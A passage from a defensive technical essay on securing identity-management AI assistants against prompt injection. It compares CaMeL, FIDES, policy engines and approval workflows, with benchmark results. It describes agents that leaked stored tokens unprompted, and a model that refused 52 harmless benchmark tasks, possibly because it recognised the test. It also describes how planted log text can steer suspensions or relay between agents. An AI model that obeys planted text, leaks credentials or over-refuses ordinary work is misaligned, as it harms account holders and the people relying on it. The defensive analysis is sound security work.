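For chat, I would choose on-behalf-of access, since it limits the assistant to what the user is allowed to do. A background agent should have its own identity, a named owner and few permissions, and it shouldn't hold passwords or long-lived tokens. SC Media reports that Okta's researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered its entire store of passwords and access tokens in a visible field without being asked. Another agent refused to type a token into a chat but posted a screenshot that showed it. Okta sells identity products and naturally recommends identity controls, but withholding a token does prevent an agent from revealing it.

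Standards in this area are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software and AI agents, which asked for comments and set no requirements. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### Checks before retrieval and before each tool call

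Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend checking permissions when the assistant retrieves data. The search code uses the company's existing access rules to limit each query to what the user may see, and it filters the results before they reach the model. If a helpdesk employee asks which administrators are exempt from multifactor authentication, the search returns nothing, and rewording the question doesn't help because the model never receives the records.

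Permission checks require accurate permissions for every source. A search index that combines several systems needs a current copy of each system's access rules, or someone who left the payroll team yesterday may still get payroll records today. The checks also don't protect against hostile text in a log that the administrator is allowed to read.

The second check is a policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, that refuses each tool call unless a rule allows it. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this default-deny approach the most critical design pattern for securing agents. An identity team might allow its assistant to look up one person's sign-ins and to suspend a non-administrator account named in an open incident. The engine would refuse everything else, including calls to tools that someone adds later and forgets to write rules for.

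A rule that codes go only to an address already on file would have stopped the Instagram attack. Meta said its own address check had failed, so teams also need to test that their rules work.

A policy engine can check whether a call is allowed, but not whether the reason behind it is sound. If planted text leads the assistant to conclude that Daniel's account is under attack, its request to suspend the account looks the same as a legitimate one. Requiring an open incident before any suspension helps only if the assistant can't open incidents itself.

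### Separating data, untrusted content and actions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a human or another reliable check approve what it does.

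The SANS and AWS guidance has a similar rule, but its third property covers only external communication, as in Willison's "lethal trifecta". An identity assistant that reads sign-in logs and suspends users, but can't send data out, satisfies the SANS and AWS rule and breaks Meta's. Meta's version suits identity assistants better, because an attacker who wants an account suspended or its authentication factors reset doesn't need to receive any data.

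Either of the first two properties is difficult to remove from an identity assistant. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, but a sign-in log without strangers' entries would omit the attacks it should record. An assistant without directory data would be of little use. The practical choice is to let the assistant read data and write reports that contain no clickable links or external images, while an administrator makes any changes outside the assistant. This takes up the administrator's time, and the organisation loses much of the automation it paid for.

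Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then turning off communication before opening internal systems. An identity assistant could similarly investigate logs in one session and make changes in a new one. However, if the second session receives a summary of the first, that summary may include the attacker's words.

Meta acknowledges that an assistant can follow the rule and still give false answers. The model in LevelBlue's tests needed no tool to report the wrong workstation.

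### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind researchers proposed CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models so that the one that chooses actions never reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose an administrator asks a CaMeL assistant to check whether someone is guessing Karita's password and, if so, to suspend her account.

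1. The planning model reads only the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program.

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the sign-in records. The planning model never sees them.

3. A second model reads the records and answers a question about them in a fixed format. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it call one.

4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.

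5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

A simplified version of the program might look like this:

```
records = get_signins(user="Karita", hours=48)
guessing = ask_second_model(
    "Is someone guessing this password?",
    records, answer=bool)
if guessing:
    suspend_user("Karita")
```

Text in a sign-in record can make the second model give the wrong answer, but it can't add a tool call or replace Karita's name with Daniel's.

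*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this protection. The tests used a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. AgentDojo is a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The tests included no policies on data, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
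|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's task figures exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model's 0.0% result may reflect only the attacks in this benchmark. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, completion fell by 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Fable 5, so the loss depends on the tasks as well as the model.

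*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the original AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a competing defence, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test, so this result may understate what CaMeL can do.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planning model had committed to a program before seeing any data. The model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions. In another failure, which would be easy to miss in an investigation, some agents couldn't get data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the program continued. An identity assistant might similarly declare an account safe after checking the wrong two days.

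CaMeL can also fail when agents work together. In one test, a database agent, a notification agent and a coordinator each used CaMeL. Planted text in the database reached the coordinator as data, but the coordinator included it in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. An assistant that investigates sign-ins and then briefs a help-desk agent could pass on planted text in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the flaw by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed by another 7 percentage points.

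Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before any of it runs. One of their example policies requires the incident response team to approve isolating any computer. Software examines every path through the program. If any path reaches the isolation step without that approval, the software rejects the program and sends the planning model a description of what to fix. The same check would suit account suspensions, but it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

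### FIDES: tracking where information came from

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, which is closer to how most assistants work. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain the design:

1. Every piece of data has two labels. One states whether it is trusted and the other lists who may read it.

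2. Data derived from several sources gets the stricter labels. It is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

3. When a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.

4. If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted from that point on.

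5. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. It can block an important action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and block a message if any recipient lacks the right to read its contents.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES without its policies. With the policies on, none succeeded. Unlike the results for filters, this result doesn't depend much on the attacker's wording, because the engine checks labels rather than text.

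This protection depends on which fields are labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues labeled exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. An identity team wouldn't have that list, and it is unclear who can write to many of the fields in a sign-in log or directory record.

The policies also stop legitimate work. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
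|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same kind of policies. In banking and Slack, however, it completed about half as many tasks as an unrestricted assistant, a drop that a company already using one would notice. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks it completed from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better still.

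### When a log decides the next step

An investigation often can't follow a fixed plan, because each record affects what to look at next. For example, if an administrator asks the assistant to find out which account is under attack and suspend it, the assistant has to get the account's name from the log.

Without a policy on the data, a CaMeL program would pass the second model's answer to the suspension tool. An attacker who planted Daniel's name could get his account suspended even though the program ran as written. A policy that blocks untrusted names would protect Daniel, but it would also block correct ones. The assistant would then need a human to approve every suspension.

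The narrower request about Karita avoids that problem, but an attacker can claim that her failed sign-ins are a scheduled test. The second model may then answer that nobody is guessing her password, in which case the program skips the suspension and the attack continues. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't rule it out.

The tags can also miss this kind of influence. If the program writes "Karita's account is safe" whenever the answer is no, that sentence comes from the trusted program, even though the attacker's text caused the program to choose it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags that follow only data are not enough for programs that make such choices. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to tag these values too, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies cases that CaMeL's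 interpreter misses.

FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a list of options. Its policy may then allow an important action, because such a short answer can hardly carry an injected instruction. This is less reassuring in identity work, where a wrong yes or no can get someone suspended and a wrong choice from a list can pick the wrong employee. Costa and colleagues didn't test this feature because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so their results don't show how well it would work in an investigation.

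One of their banking tasks resembles the identity problem. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, which an attacker could have written, and showed the model the trusted amounts and dates. The model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. An identity assistant could similarly count failed sign-ins by account, time and source address without reading user-agent strings. But an attacker could still cause a suspension by repeatedly guessing Daniel's password, and no label would prevent this because the sign-in records would be accurate.

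Neither design can safely handle a request to follow whatever steps a log entry or an outsider's ticket recommends. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the planning model would have to read the untrusted text to get the steps, which would defeat the separation. FIDES blocked many banking tasks because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An identity team can avoid the problem by keeping approved response procedures in a trusted store and using the log only to choose among them.

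### What a human approver sees

Many of these designs leave the difficult cases to a person. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a human, however confident the model is. This is sensible because an attacker might be able to make the model confident in a wrong answer but can't easily change the impact of an action such as deleting an account.

Approvers rely on the information on the screen to judge an action. If the model writes the summary, planted text can influence both the action and the explanation for it. An approver might read that Daniel's account shows signs of an attack and never learn that the claim came from a stranger's failed sign-in. In some products, fixed scoring protects the recommendation, but a model may still write the explanation.

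Ordinary code should therefore build the main part of the approval screen from the tool call. The screen should show the exact change and the account's unique identifier as well as its display name, since an attacker may have chosen the display name. With the tags in CaMeL or FIDES, the screen could also show where each value came from. An approver who saw that Daniel's name came from the user agent of a failed sign-in would have good reason to stop.

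People also approve things without reading them. Meta gives a user "blindly confirming" a warning as an example of how its rule can fail, and Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, but neither gives a rate for access reviews. The closest evidence is a study of phone permissions by Groschupp and colleagues. The model's explanations persuaded many participants who had disagreed with it, even though they had no queue of other requests to clear.

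Suppose an administrator confirms 40 actions a day and one in 1,000 results from an attack. The administrator would see a bad request about once every 25 working days, by which time clicking "approve" has become a habit. Asking for approval less often would help, as would not letting one click approve a bulk change to hundreds of accounts. An organisation could also measure the problem by occasionally adding a harmless test request that the approver ought to refuse.

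### Controlling files and memories

The labels in FIDES can also record who might have written a piece of data. If a summary draws on two documents, its possible writers are everyone who could edit either one:

writers(summary) = writers(document 1) ∪ writers(document 2)

An identity team could use this to protect the Conditional Access agent's guidance file. The rule would let a file define break-glass accounts only if everyone who can edit it belongs to the identity team. The document the contractor altered would fail this check, even if nobody noticed the extra account.

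The team would also need change control. It could keep the document in a system that records every edit, have a second person approve each change, and upload only the approved version. As a last check before each upload, it would compare the document with the security team's separate list of break-glass accounts. These steps would slow urgent updates, and they won't stop an attacker who takes over both an editor's and an approver's account.

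The same rule is hard to apply to a help-desk assistant that searches thousands of documents. It would be easier to apply it only to answers about who can approve access or reset authentication factors, drawing those answers from a small collection with trusted writers. Meta similarly suggests filtering an agent's sources by author, with human review for documents the filter wrongly excludes.

Saved memories need a record of their origin too, because the user may have forgotten the document they came from. *SoK* (2026) reviews two defences. A-MemGuard checks whether memories agree, which could fail if an attacker plants several that do. SMSR uses protected keys to establish where a memory came from, and its developers tested it mainly on invented company scenarios. For an assistant that affects access, I would turn persistent memory off unless the team has a clear use for it.

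### Recording, undoing and withdrawing

To investigate a bad change, a team needs to know what the assistant read as well as what it did. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them. They also recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that a manipulated agent can't destroy the backups needed to undo its changes. The logs will contain private data and any text the attacker planted. If an investigator asks an assistant to summarise them, that text could manipulate the assistant too.

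Detecting unusual behaviour takes time to set up, because agents don't behave like people. The guidance suggests collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the detection rules. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running during those 30 days, so default-deny rules need to be in place from the start.

When an agent misbehaves, the guidance recommends doing four things at once:

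- revoke its credentials and end its sessions
- block its outgoing traffic
- disable its tools and preserve its current state
- restrict its data and record more detail

An automatic cut-off can stop a manipulated assistant faster than a person can, for example when the assistant suspends more than three accounts in ten minutes. An attacker might trigger the cut-off on purpose to deprive the security team of its assistant, so the team needs to be able to work without it.

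An organisation should rehearse stopping an assistant before an incident requires it. Microsoft says nobody can stop or pause a run of the Conditional Access agent once it has started, although a run may take only a few minutes. Turning off the schedule prevents later runs. The team should also check whether removing the agent's permissions interrupts a run, and cancel any ServiceNow requests that could still lead to an automatic change.

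Removing the agent doesn't undo its policies, so the team needs a saved copy of the earlier policies and a tested way to restore them. The team should also confirm that the break-glass accounts still work.

### Controls for each type of attack

An assistant will usually need several of these controls together. The table lists the control I think would be most effective against each attack. Of the controls here, only CaMeL and FIDES have measured drawbacks, and those measurements come from general assistants rather than IAM products.

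| Attack | Strongest control | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in a chat | On-behalf-of access with default-deny rules on tool calls | Someone has to write and maintain rules for every tool | Misuse of actions that the rules allow |
| Ordinary request from someone without the right to the result | Permission and identity checks in code before retrieval or action | Accurate permissions for every source; extra steps for people who can't sign in | Files shared too widely; weak identity checks |
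| Instruction in a log or directory record | CaMeL or FIDES, with policies on important arguments | 5 to 46 percentage points fewer tasks completed in most of the tests above | Planted text can change a yes-or-no answer |
| False information in a log summary | Original records shown beside the summary | Slower investigations | Administrators who read only the summary |
| Forged procedure document | Trusted writers for documents about access | Fewer sources and more editorial work | Mistakes or compromised accounts among those writers |
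| Altered guidance file | Second approver and a separate break-glass list | Slower updates | Attacker who controls both an editor and an approver |
| False memory | No persistent memory | Users have to repeat information | False information within the current conversation |
| Careless approvals in past access reviews | Earlier approvals count only if they have a specific reason | More work for reviewers | Reviewers who write routine reasons |
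| Leak through a link, image or tool | Outgoing channels blocked in code | Loss of web and email features | Allowed sites that pass data on |
| Generated policy that allows too much | Comparison with the old policy and a protected upper limit | Someone has to maintain the limit | A wrong limit; changes to group membership |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Default-deny rules, with no free text from access requests in the training data | Less training data | Bad recommendations that a person accepts |
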